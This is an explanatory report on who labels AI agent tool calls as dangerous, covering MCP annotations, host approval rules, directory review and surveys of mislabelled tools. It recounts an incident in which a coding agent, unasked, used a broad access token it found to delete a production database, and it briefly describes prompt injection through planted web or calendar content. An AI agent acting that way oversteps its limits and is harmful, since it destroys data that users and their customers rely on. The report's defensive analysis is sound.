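# Who should classify an AI agent's action as dangerous, and what happens when the label is wrong

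## What a danger label does and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person's input. To read or change anything outside the conversation, such as a file or a calendar, the agent calls functions known as tools. Some of those changes do damage, so the software that runs the agent has to decide whether to allow each call, ask a person first or block it. It bases that decision partly on danger labels, which are statements by anyone about how harmful a tool, or one particular use of it, can be.

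The label may come from the tool's author, an outside reviewer, or a program that judges each call just before it runs. All of these sources are sometimes wrong, and some have an incentive to mislabel. The problem is much older than software. Shippers declare whether their own containers hold dangerous goods, chemical companies classify their own products, and audited firms often pay their auditors. How well those arrangements have worked can help us decide who should label an agent's actions, though not all of that experience applies to agents.

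Danger labels matter more as agents do more than read. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Stein estimated usage from downloads, so the figures reflect what people installed and are only indirect evidence of what their agents did.

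### From a request to a deletion

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old files. The user is working in a host, the application that runs the agent and forwards its calls. The host is connected to a server, a program that supplies tools, including one named delete_file. The host and server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common open standard for connecting agents to tools that others supply.

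Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs this exchange, has the server send the host a list of its tools, each with a name, a specification of the inputs it accepts, and usually a description. The model selects delete_file and fills in the arguments, such as the location of an old draft. The host sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server, which deletes the file and reports back. This call, with these arguments at this point in the task, is an action.

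The host can step in after the model chooses to delete files and before the deletion happens. In Anthropic's own applications, users can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude, the company's model, can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends anyone an invitation. A host can also use a label to decide whether to ask for confirmation. If the tool's author has marked delete_file as destructive, the host can show a dialog that lists the files to be deleted. If the author has marked it as read-only, the host may skip the dialog. Contributors to the standard describe these confirmation prompts on the Model Context Protocol blog as the most common use of such labels today.

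The label doesn't restrict what a tool can do. A delete tool labeled read-only can still delete files, and the same contributors advise anyone who needs a guarantee to rely on network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach). The standard also doesn't require a host to ask a person for approval before a call. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design to the host.

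### Hazard and risk

Chemical regulators distinguish hazard from risk, two words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. HSE's *What is classification?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines hazard as the potential of a thing to cause harm. It defines risk as the chance that the hazard will harm somebody or the environment, along with how serious the harm could be. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* links the two through exposure. A drum of acid is equally hazardous in a locked store and in a school corridor, but the risk is much higher in the corridor, where more people could come into contact with the acid.

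Chemical labels describe hazard rather than risk, because a supplier can test what a liquid does to skin but cannot know who will handle it. Similarly, *Telling others about the classification*, from HSENI, the regulator in Northern Ireland, says that the supplier's safety data sheet gives an employer the information for a risk assessment but is not itself one.

The hazard of a delete tool is likewise that it destroys data. The risk depends on which data it deletes, whether a copy exists and who relies on it. There is almost none for a scratch file, but the risk is grave for a production database, the live one that a business runs on.

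PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, met both halves of this in April 2026. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential problem and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database. When Jeremy Crane, the founder, asked for an explanation, the agent's reply described a guess that the deletion would affect staging only. (A model writes such a reply after the event, so it is weak evidence of what produced the action.)

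Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that carried the broadest permissions Railway offers, and used it to send a single volumeDelete request. Railway's API, which other programs use to send it commands, treated staging and production the same.

A label on the tool, "deletes a volume permanently", would have been true of either volume. It might have prompted a useful question to a person, but it could not have distinguished the harmless call from the disastrous one. To do that, someone or something has to label the action, and must be able to see the volume's identifier and look up what the volume holds. The problem is worse for general-purpose tools. Abdelwahab prints the request as a terminal command, and a tool that runs terminal commands can list a folder or delete a company's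 records depending on the command, so any single label on it will be badly wrong for some of its calls.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to a stronger one, combines a label on the tool with a judgment of each call. The label marks, among other things, whether the tool only reads or also changes something. A program then estimates the chance that a proposed call, including its arguments, is wrong, and requires more confidence before the small model may carry out a change or deletion itself. Younesi notes that two nearly identical calls can have quite different consequences because of a single argument.

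### Who can write the label

A self-declared label, which the tool's supplier sets, can reflect facts about the tool that nobody else can easily find out. Until the PocketOS incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its dashboard, but a deletion made through the API took effect at once. No one could tell this from the name volumeDelete.

A tool's author can't see how the tool will be used. Under the architecture in the Model Context Protocol documentation, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means the author writes the label without knowing the task or the agent's other tools. A function that searches email is fairly safe until the same agent can also read strangers' web pages and send messages out. An instruction planted on a page can then make the agent send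 private mail to an outsider. The author benefits from a "safe" label because fewer dialogs interrupt the tool and people use it more, but if the label is false, the user suffers most of the loss.

A third-party label comes from an outside reviewer, who has less to gain from the tool's success but often has less information about it. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three language models gave tools preliminary ratings from 1 to 5 based only on their names and descriptions, and people audited the cases of broad disagreement. The scale puts read-only tools at level 1 and irreversible actions at level 4. A tool for permanent deletion would be at level 4 whatever it deletes, because the annotators never see the files. A reviewer with the source code and a test account would learn more, but would still be judging the tool before it acts, and a server's list of tools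 can change after the review. The reviewer's incentives depend largely on who pays. A reviewer paid by the tool's author has a reason to keep that client happy. A company that runs its own catalogue wants to list many tools, but its reputation is also tied to them. A wrong label may damage either reviewer's reputation, but any files lost would be someone else's.

A runtime-inferred label comes from software that judges an action just before it runs, when the most information about the circumstances is available. Cursor, whose coding agent PocketOS was using, has built a classifier that can inspect the user's workspace before it allows or blocks an action. Such a system may still have no information about the server's internals, including whether a deletion can be undone. It can also be inconsistent. Cursor's engineers looked for cases that the classifier would allow six times and block four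 times, and usually traced them to instructions that were too loose.

The company that sells the agent often supplies this judge too. Both kinds of mistake hurt the company, because needless stops make the product tedious and a deleted database makes the news, but not to the same degree as they hurt the people affected. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Its customers were car rental firms that had not set the agent's permissions, and Crane spent a day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

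### False, missing, vague, outdated, overstated

The most obvious failure is a false label. For example, if delete_file is marked read-only, the host skips the confirmation dialog. This report uses the shipping term "misdeclaration" for a label that understates or misdescribes the danger, whether on purpose or by mistake.

A dangerous tool with no label is undeclared. MCP makes labels optional, and many servers omit them. MCP's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, but hosts differ in how strictly they follow those defaults. The same unlabelled deletion tool can therefore prompt a confirmation dialog in one application and run immediately in another.

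Vague labels are harder to police because they may be true. "Can modify data" covers both renaming a file and erasing a disk, so it gives a host little reason to treat them differently. Vague reassurance is worse, and under the Northern Irish guidance, chemical suppliers should keep words such as "safe", "non-toxic" and "eco" off any product they have classified as hazardous, even in its brand name. A delete tool named safe_cleanup would raise the same objection.

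Labels also go out of date. On 1 May 2026, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted through its API would now be recoverable for 48 hours, as on the dashboard. An "irreversible" label on volumeDelete would have been correct in March but wrong by May. That outdated label errs towards caution, but an update that removed an undo feature would leave an action labelled "safe" when it no longer was, even though the label was correct when written.

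A label can also overstate the danger, which is over-declaration. Erring this way is usually prudent for a single call, but over thousands of calls it wears out the person who has to answer the prompts. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most prompts false alarms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude rated 998,481 tool calls and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Those ratings are a model's estimates, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. But if the figure is roughly the share of actions that are dangerous, 1,000 calls would include about 8 dangerous ones. A hypothetical check with a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 5% would stop all 8, along with about 50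 harmless calls. Roughly six out of seven prompts would then be for harmless calls, and a user who learns from them to click "approve" will probably approve the dangerous calls too.

### When a false label pays

A read-only mark on a delete tool looks the same whether its author wanted to avoid confirmation dialogs or copied a setting from another tool and forgot to change it. An author who made a mistake needs clearer definitions, a test that would have caught it, and an easy way to correct it. An author who lied already knew the label was false, so the remedy is to make lying less worthwhile. PocketOS lost its database without anyone lying, so a heavier fine for false labels would have changed nothing. Railway's 48-hour undo makes the action itself less dangerous, so the next wrong guess will do less harm.

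For deliberate misdeclaration there is a simple test, a standard piece of the economics of crime. Let s be what the labeller saves or gains by the false label, p the chance of detection, and F the penalty on detection. The labeller pockets s either way and expects to pay pF, so lying does not pay when

s < pF

This is the deterrence condition. In an invented example, a developer expects to earn an extra $2,000 (s) by marking a delete tool as read-only. Reviewers catch one such label in fifty, so p is 0.02, and the penalty is $50,000. The expected penalty is therefore only $1,000, and the developer can expect to profit from the false label. To deter it, the authorities could raise the penalty above $100,000 or catch more than one false label in twenty-five. They could also reduce s below $1,000, for instance by making the dialogs on honestly labelled tools less annoying. The same inequality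 applies to cargo shipping, and this report gives the real fees and detection rates later.

The condition assumes that the labeller knows the truth and weighs the odds. Someone who sincerely believes a wrong label doesn't make that calculation. Penalties can still lead that person to check more carefully, but they can also lead them to label everything dangerous, or to leave the label off where the rules allow it.

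It also assumes that detection leads to payment. If the developer in the example published under a throwaway name, reviewers who find the false label may never find the developer, and can then only remove the tool. If the developer can be found but owns only $10,000, the real F is $10,000 whatever penalty the rules set, and reviewers would have to catch more than one in five false labels to make honesty more profitable.

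Finally, the inequality does not include the harm to other people. Both s and F measure only what the labeller stands to gain or lose. Unless someone sets the penalty or the detection effort with other people's losses in mind, a developer who gains $2,000 from a false label faces the same calculation whether the tool deletes a stranger's holiday photographs or the bookings of every car rental firm that depends on one database. Even a penalty large enough to deter most liars compensates nobody unless the money goes to the people who lost their data.

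## Labels written by the tool's author: annotations in the Model Context Protocol

MCP lets a tool's author attach danger labels, called annotations, in a fixed format. The host receives them with the tool's name and description, before the agent has called anything. Four yes-or-no annotations, in the standard since March 2025, describe how the tool behaves.

| Annotation | What the author answers | Value if the author leaves it out | What a host can do with the answer |
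|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool only read, and change nothing? | No | Skip the confirmation dialog if yes |
| destructiveHint | If it changes something, can it delete or overwrite, rather than only add? | Yes | Show a warning before the call if yes |
| idempotentHint | Does a second call with the same arguments have no further effect? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check what comes back for planted instructions if yes |

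A tool that only reads can't destroy anything, so destructiveHint matters only when readOnlyHint is "no". For delete_file, the author should answer "no" to readOnlyHint and "yes" to destructiveHint. A tool that files a new bug report changes the bug tracker, but only by adding to it, so both answers are "no".

The third annotation, `idempotentHint`, marks whether repeating a call has no further effect, which matters when a connection drops halfway through and the agent might retry. Deleting the same file twice does no more harm than deleting it once, but sending the same email twice puts two copies in somebody's inbox. The fourth, `openWorldHint`, marks whether a tool interacts with anything outside, and it is the least precise of the four. "Outside" can mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs, so two careful authors could label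 the same tool differently.

The defaults are cautious, so an author who wants hosts to treat a tool as harmless has to declare it harmless. The standard also requires hosts to treat every annotation as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and lets each host decide which servers to trust.

### What a hint is worth when the host can't trust it

That rule came out of a disagreement among the designers, which contributors described on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it. Since they couldn't, he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable", where "client" means the host's side of the connection. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the optional display title. The designers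 compromised by calling every annotation a hint, making distrust the default, and letting each host decide how much weight to give a hint from a server it knows something about.

Hosmer is right about hostile authors. Someone who wants to delete a stranger's files will label the tool read-only, and a host that skips its confirmation dialog because of that label lets the attacker decide whether the user is asked. But many servers belong to people the host's owner knows. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can find out who wrote each label and have a wrong one corrected. A label is also easier to believe when it goes against its author's interest. Labeling a tool destructive makes dialogs more likely, so a host risks little by believing that label, even from a stranger.

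The same contributors proposed some tests for any new annotation. One is whether it is useful even if the server isn't trusted. A display title passes because the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen, but a read-only mark from an unknown server fails because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the mark is true. Another test is whether the proposal is a hint, which feeds into a decision and stays useful even when some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which has to hold every time. If an annotation's value depends on its being true, the contributors want something that can enforce it, such as limits on the server's permissions.

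readOnlyHint is an awkward case under that second test. A host can safely use it to group tools on a screen, but a host that uses it to skip a confirmation dialog is treating it as a guarantee that the tool is read-only, which the annotation does not enforce.

Even an honest label on an email search tool doesn't show that the same agent also reads strangers' web pages and can send messages. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Researchers demonstrated the problem by combining a malicious description in a Google Calendar event with a server that reads calendars and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The calendar tool's author could truthfully have marked that tool read-only. The contributors therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session.

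Several open proposals would give hosts the information to detect such a combination. One, from staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. With these labels, a host could detect that a session had already touched strangers' content and ask for approval before anything left the machine. An interest group formed to consider the proposals together. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, allows the group to recommend changes but not make them.

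In late November 2026, the group's open questions on the Model Context Protocol site still included whether to allow runtime annotations, which could change from one call to the next. In principle, a server could then label the deletion of a scratch volume differently from the deletion of a production database, which a fixed label on volumeDelete can't do. The tool's supplier would still write the label, though.

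### What an author gains from a "safe" label

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is one host that acts on annotations. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out Codex's default rule from the source code. Codex asks the user before a call unless the annotations mark the tool as not destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system.

A tool that searches a bug tracker therefore runs at once if its author has marked it read-only. So does a tool that adds a line to a local list, if its author has marked it non-destructive and closed-world. A tool that sends email still brings up a dialog, even if its author correctly marks it non-destructive, because it reaches other people. A delete tool brings up a dialog if its author labels it correctly or doesn't label it, but not if the author wrongly marks it read-only and non-destructive.

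OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex always asks for approval when a tool is annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only. This rule catches some careless labeling, but it doesn't help when both labels wrongly describe a dangerous tool as safe.

In July 2026 Codex gained a setting called writes mode, which runs tools marked read-only without asking and prompts for the rest. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Writes Mode* that the cautious defaults push authors to annotate their tools, because users are prompted when a tool has no annotation. This incentive is good when the tool only searches, but someone who writes a delete tool has the same incentive to mark it read-only. A read-only mark can also make a tool faster, because since version 0.134.0 Codex has been able to run such tools at the same time instead of one after another (Vaughan, *MCP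 readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, 2026). If the mark is false, two changes to the same file may collide.

Tool authors and administrators notice which labels stop the permission prompts. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission to Run All (read-only)*, one user complained that ChatGPT had begun to ask before every call to a company's internal tools, even though they were labeled read-only, and that the prompts were too disruptive for the people using them. Another user had fixed a similar problem by setting destructiveHint to "false" and reconnecting the server. If those tools only read data, both labels were accurate. But the user chose the label for its effect on the prompts, and the same fix would occur to someone whose tool did more than read.

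In June 2026, swarup-padhi-glean (2026), in *[Plugin] Mark run_tool read-only when HITL gates it*, changed a plugin so that it labelled its tool run_tool read-only whenever the plugin was going to ask for approval itself and the host could show the question. (HITL stands for "human in the loop".) The aim was to spare users a redundant second prompt from the host. A tool that needs an approval prompt presumably does more than read, so the label is probably false and would count as a misdeclaration in this report. But the developer explained the change openly, and a person can still refuse the call. None of the four annotations means "this server will ask the user", so the developer used the one that would avoid the host's prompt.

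In the deterrence condition, s is the author's benefit from fewer prompts and faster runs. The standard provides no inspector and no penalty, so the expected penalty for a false label, pF, is close to zero unless someone else supplies them, as a directory can by reviewing tools before it lists them. A hostile author gains much more than convenience, but even an ordinary author has a small incentive to understate a tool's danger, and the standard does nothing to offset it.

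### Many tools carry no label at all

Several researchers surveyed MCP tools in 2026. Some counted labels and one group compared descriptions with code, but none measured how many tool authors lie.

The best evidence on the share of tools without labels comes from a random sample. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 in the official MCP registry, the public list where authors publish their servers. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of the 2,766 tools they offered had no annotations. Among 24 well-known servers that Afsar had picked by hand for an earlier test, 41.5% of tools had none, so surveys of popular servers probably overstate the share of tools with labels.

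Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had no annotations. This suggests that authors make one decision about labels for the whole server, or inherit it from the framework they build on, rather than considering each tool. Afsar's sample covers only servers that users install through npm, a popular distributor of JavaScript packages, and run on their own machines. These servers made up about 31% of the registry.

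Developers probably omit many annotations because they don't know about them. They learn MCP partly by copying examples, and one of the project's own examples, a demonstration server named Everything, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools. In January, olaservo (2026) proposed annotating the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. The project merged the change on 17 May, more than a year after annotations entered the standard.

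Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, looked at a different part of the registry, the remote servers that answer over the internet. On 27 July 2026 they copied the registry and asked 9,234 such servers for their lists of tools. They got lists from 4,838 servers, covering 98,291 tools, and recorded the four annotations exactly as sent. They called none of the tools, so their census shows only what the tools' authors declare.

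About 74% of the tools carried at least one of the four annotations, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one annotation drops to 52.8%. The most common combination in the full census (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open to outside systems) covers 39.9% of tools, but only 7.3% when that publisher's tools are excluded. A publisher can fill in annotations from a template without considering each tool.

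Tool authors had set destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but they had also marked most of those tools as read-only, so the hint didn't apply. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and only 3.1%, or about 3,000 tools, were marked as destructive. Excluding the big publisher barely changes these shares, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

Going by this census, a host that warned only about tools marked destructive would rarely warn anybody. A figure as low as 3.1% doesn't show that tool authors are hiding dangerous tools, and Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what tool authors intended. Many tools only read, and under the cautious defaults a host should treat an unlabelled tool as destructive anyway.

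### Descriptions that don't match the code

Checking whether a label is true requires looking at what the tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for descriptions, the ordinary sentences a model reads to learn what a tool is for, but didn't test the four annotations. Their results give some evidence of how accurately tool authors describe their own tools, but only indirect evidence of how accurate the yes-or-no labels are.

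The team collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, a program gathered the description and the code, following function calls up to three levels deep. It then asked a language model whether the description and code agreed and, in a separate query, whether they disagreed. If the two answers conflicted, it used a third query to decide.

The double questioning made a large difference. On 400 hand-checked tools, the model missed more than half of the mismatches when the researchers asked only whether the description and code agreed. When they asked only whether the two disagreed, it found every mismatch, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure, which asked both questions, made 13 mistakes on the 400 tools.

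The program found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of all tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description, and 35% of the servers had at least one. The true share of inconsistent tools may be somewhat higher. A hand check of 200 tools that the program had passed as consistent found 5 that weren't. If that rate holds for the roughly 15,000 tools it passed, it missed almost 400. Adding those and subtracting its false alarms would bring the share among described tools to about 13%.

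Most of these mismatches don't understate a danger. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that promised more than the code could do, which wastes the user's time but needn't hurt anyone. For example, one tool was described as offering weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. In about a quarter of the cases, the description left out side effects, such as changing a file's permissions or sending data elsewhere. One tool was supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service, and another was supposed only to repeat a message but added a secret key to its reply.

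In the most troubling example, the description of a tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange said that a confirmation prompt would require the user's explicit approval, but the code submitted the order immediately. A model could reasonably have called the tool because, according to the description, the user would still have a chance to stop the trade. Shi and colleagues don't know whether the tool's author lied, planned a prompt and never wrote it, or removed one and forgot to update the description. They found that 8.27% of servers account for about 60% of mismatches between descriptions and code, and that mismatches on the same server tend to be of the same type. Either shared habits and copied templates or a few dishonest authors would produce this pattern.

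A description can also be accurate when a user installs the server and wrong a week later. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. In 40.6% of them, the meaning or destination of something had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Usually the server's author had rewritten its description, and some of those edits were surely harmless rewording. More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different internet address under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

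These figures don't cover annotations either, because the registry keeps no history of tool definitions. If an author changed a delete tool's label from destructive to read-only, the registry's records wouldn't show the change. But the figures are relevant to whether a server can be trusted. The contributors who described the designers' dispute also observed that most hosts treat installation as the sign that a server is trustworthy. Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a user's judgment at installation can soon be out of date.

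### Whether anybody asks before a destructive call

A wrong label does damage only if the host would have acted on a correct one. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues read the source code of both servers and hosts to see whether a person would get the chance to refuse a destructive call. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

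A server can itself ask the user for approval through a mechanism called elicitation, in which the server sends a question to the host and the host relays it to the user. If the host doesn't support elicitation, some servers refuse to act and others go ahead without approval.

For the server side, the team sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 at random from the rest. A program picked out tools that looked destructive. Two language models from different companies then judged a sample of 366, with a third model settling disagreements, and the models classified 269 as destructive. Two people checked 60 of the judgments and agreed with the models on nearly all the confirmation steps. They also found that the models had labeled a few harmless or reversible actions as destructive, such as renaming a project.

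From this sample and a closer reading of 40 repositories, the researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). About 20% have only a destructive annotation and about 70% have neither, though the margins of error on this split are wide. Another 8.9% have a check that the model can satisfy by itself, for instance by adding "confirm=true" to the call. Fewer than 1% require confirmation from a person.

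The 40 repositories also give some idea of how many destructive tools lack the label. Yao and colleagues classified 319 of the 1,519 tools there (21%) as destructive, while tool authors labeled 3.1% as destructive in Trofimov and Novikov's census. The gap doesn't measure how many labels are false, because the samples come from different parts of the registry and Yao and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers actions not ordinarily called destructive, such as sending an email on the user's behalf.

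The team traced how 41 open-source hosts handle an ordinary tool call under default settings. Twenty-five were finished applications, and 16 were software kits for building agents. Seven hosts ask the user before ordinary calls, and 32, including all 16 kits, have no approval step. Of the remaining two, Qwen Code leaves the decision to a classifier, and Codex CLI decides from the annotations.

In the 39 hosts other than Codex and Qwen Code, a destructive annotation had no effect. Each host either asked the user for approval regardless of the annotation or ran the tool without asking. The researchers confirmed some of this in live runs, in which they told several hosts to delete a note entitled "old draft" using a delete tool labeled destructive. One application and four of the kits deleted the note without asking. Codex showed a dialog, and canceling it stopped the deletion.

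A read-only label has slightly more effect. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is one of the seven hosts that ask for confirmation, but it skips this step for tools marked read-only. A "safe" label can therefore remove a dialog in at least two widely used products, while an honest "destructive" label usually changes nothing.

Server developers and host developers each tend to leave it to the other to ask the user for confirmation. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off its confirmation by default, reasoning that hosts check destructive calls themselves. Makers of agent kits leave approval to the developers who use them. According to the Model Context Protocol contributors, many developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than the standard offers. Yao and colleagues describe a database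 server that asks before it drops a whole database, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. If connected to Cline, a popular coding agent, the server would drop the database without either program asking the user.

### What happens if hosts start to rely on labels

The researchers then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host application and checked whether a person would have to approve the call. Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced approval. That is close to the 64% of applications that have no approval step, because servers so rarely require approval themselves. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%. These percentages are shares of tool-host pairs, not of actual calls, so a deletion tool that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one from the same part of the sample.

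They also calculated how the 25 applications would fare under other rules:

| Rule | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools for which the host or server asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the author has declared the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
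| Every server refuses when it can't ask | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Getting every host to relay questions would achieve little, since most servers never ask any. Making every server refuse when it can't ask would stop the unapproved calls, but it would also make most destructive tools unusable in most applications. Servers would refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host's own dialog, because a server can't see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts should be able to tell servers that they obtain approval themselves. If servers could tell hosts the same thing, the developer of run_tool would not have needed a misleading label.

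The third rule does far more for safety and is roughly what the standard's cautious defaults imply. But it also raises the share of harmless tools that trigger an approval prompt from 32.5% to 82.6%, mostly because their authors haven't labelled them. The figure covers only harmless tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive, often because of a word in the name, so it doesn't predict how often every search or calendar lookup would trigger a prompt. Even so, a user who has to approve that many harmless calls will probably start approving them without reading.

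The 5.4% that would still run are destructive tools that their authors have declared read-only or non-destructive, and whose servers don't prompt for confirmation. Such a label seldom makes a difference at present, because a host that never prompts runs the tool whatever its label, and a host that always prompts shows the user a dialog regardless. Once hosts prompt for every tool except those declared safe, a false "safe" label alone would let one of these tools delete data without the user's confirmation.

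The true share is probably larger than 5.4%, because the program that searched for destructive tools missed most of them. In the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, it had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools. Including the missed tools raised the remaining share across all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%.

Not all of these labels are false. OpenAI advises authors to set destructiveHint to "false" on tools that don't delete or overwrite the user's data. An author who follows that advice correctly labels a message-sending tool as non-destructive, although Yao and colleagues count it as destructive. Codex avoids this problem by skipping the dialog only if the tool is also closed to outside systems. Some of the other labels will be mistakes and some may be lies, but you can't tell which from the source code alone.

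There is also reason to expect more false labels under the new rule than the researchers found under the old one, because they measured labels when most hosts ignored them and a false label brought a tool's developer little benefit. If every host showed a dialog for every tool not declared safe, the benefit of a "safe" label would grow with the number of dialogs it removed. That would give developers of harmless tools a good reason to start labelling them, which would bring the 82.6% down, but it would also give developers of dangerous tools a good reason to mislabel theirs.

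Hosts could reduce the risk from false labels in two ways. Yao and colleagues point out that a host can skip the approval dialog only for tools marked read-only and still ask about those merely declared non-destructive, though users would then see more prompts. A host could also follow the standard strictly and ignore "safe" labels from servers it has no reason to trust. An untrusted server would then gain nothing by mislabeling a dangerous tool, but the host would also ignore an accurate label on a harmless search tool. Users of that tool would have to keep clicking "approve" until someone other than its author vouched for it.

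## Labels checked by a directory: how OpenAI and Anthropic review tools

OpenAI runs a directory of servers that users can connect to ChatGPT and Codex, and Anthropic runs one for Claude. Both companies check a server before listing it. The server's author still writes the annotations, but the company can refuse to list the server until the author corrects them. A host therefore has somewhat more reason to believe a "safe" label on a listed tool than on an unlisted one.

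### Submitting a tool to OpenAI

Suppose a developer has built an online file storage server with tools named search_files and delete_file. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the developer must first verify the personal or business name that will appear in the directory. The developer then enters the server's address and selects "Scan Tools", which copies each tool's name, description, input specification and annotations into a draft. The developer must also provide test prompts with the expected responses and, if users have to log in, the password to a demo account. OpenAI may then run automated scans or have a person review the server.

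OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, as they stood in October 2026, require the developer to set readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint to true or false on every tool, so MCP's defaults don't apply. "Plugin" is OpenAI's name for the package used to list a server in the directory. readOnlyHint should be true for search_files and false for any tool that saves a file, starts a job, queues work or sends a message.

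The developer has to mark delete_file as destructive even if deleted files go to a recycle bin, because under the guidelines an undo option doesn't by itself make an action non-destructive. By that rule, Railway's volumeDelete is destructive even with its new 48-hour undo. This seems right, since an undo only helps someone who notices the loss in time. The guidelines also define irreversible messages and transactions as destructive. This is broader than OpenAI's other advice to developers, where the test was whether a tool deletes or overwrites the user's data.

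In spring 2026, OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that developers would have to explain their annotations in writing before they could submit. By October OpenAI had dropped the requirement, though its page on server review still mentions the explanations. Developers now write an explanation only to appeal after the automated review flags an annotation. Having to explain why a tool is read-only might make a careless developer notice that it isn't, so dropping the requirement removes a small check on mistakes. It matters less for dishonest developers, who could always have written a false explanation.

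A developer whose server fails review can fix it and resubmit, or appeal. OpenAI can remove a listed plugin at any time and without notice. According to its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), OpenAI can disable a suspicious app immediately and notify the administrators of affected business accounts.

### Disagreements over the category

Some disputed labels come from developers who know what their tool does. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim asked other developers about an app that OpenAI had rejected months after its submission. OpenAI said that one or more annotations didn't seem to match the tools' behaviour, but didn't name the tool. Hyunje_kim suspected one that was labelled read-only and opened a session on their own company's server. The session was a temporary record that later calls could add to.

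That label had some justification, since the tool didn't change the user's files or accounts and the company regularly cleared the sessions. But the tool did create a temporary record, and in April 2026 OpenAI reserved readOnlyHint for tools that change nothing outside ChatGPT. The October guidelines explicitly rule out read-only labels for tools that start "stateful jobs or workflows". The developer planned to change the label. Reading the code wouldn't have settled whether a temporary record counts as a change.

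In the same thread, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf agreed that openWorldHint wasn't well defined, and suggested asking whether anyone other than the user can see the effect. By that test, a Slack message is open-world but a web search presumably isn't. Under the October guidelines, however, a web search is open-world, so an author who followed the forum advice could have a label that the directory now treats as wrong.

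Developers who replied to OpenAI's spring announcement complained that they had to guess which label was wrong. One was on a fourth rejection, with a wait of one or two weeks each time. Another, whose app had failed on its test cases, found nothing in the server's logs to suggest that anyone had tested it. OpenAI told developers to reply to the rejection email for details, then had to fix a problem that was blocking their replies. Developers who don't know which label is wrong can keep changing labels until the app passes, and the labels that pass may not be accurate.

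### Submitting a tool to Anthropic
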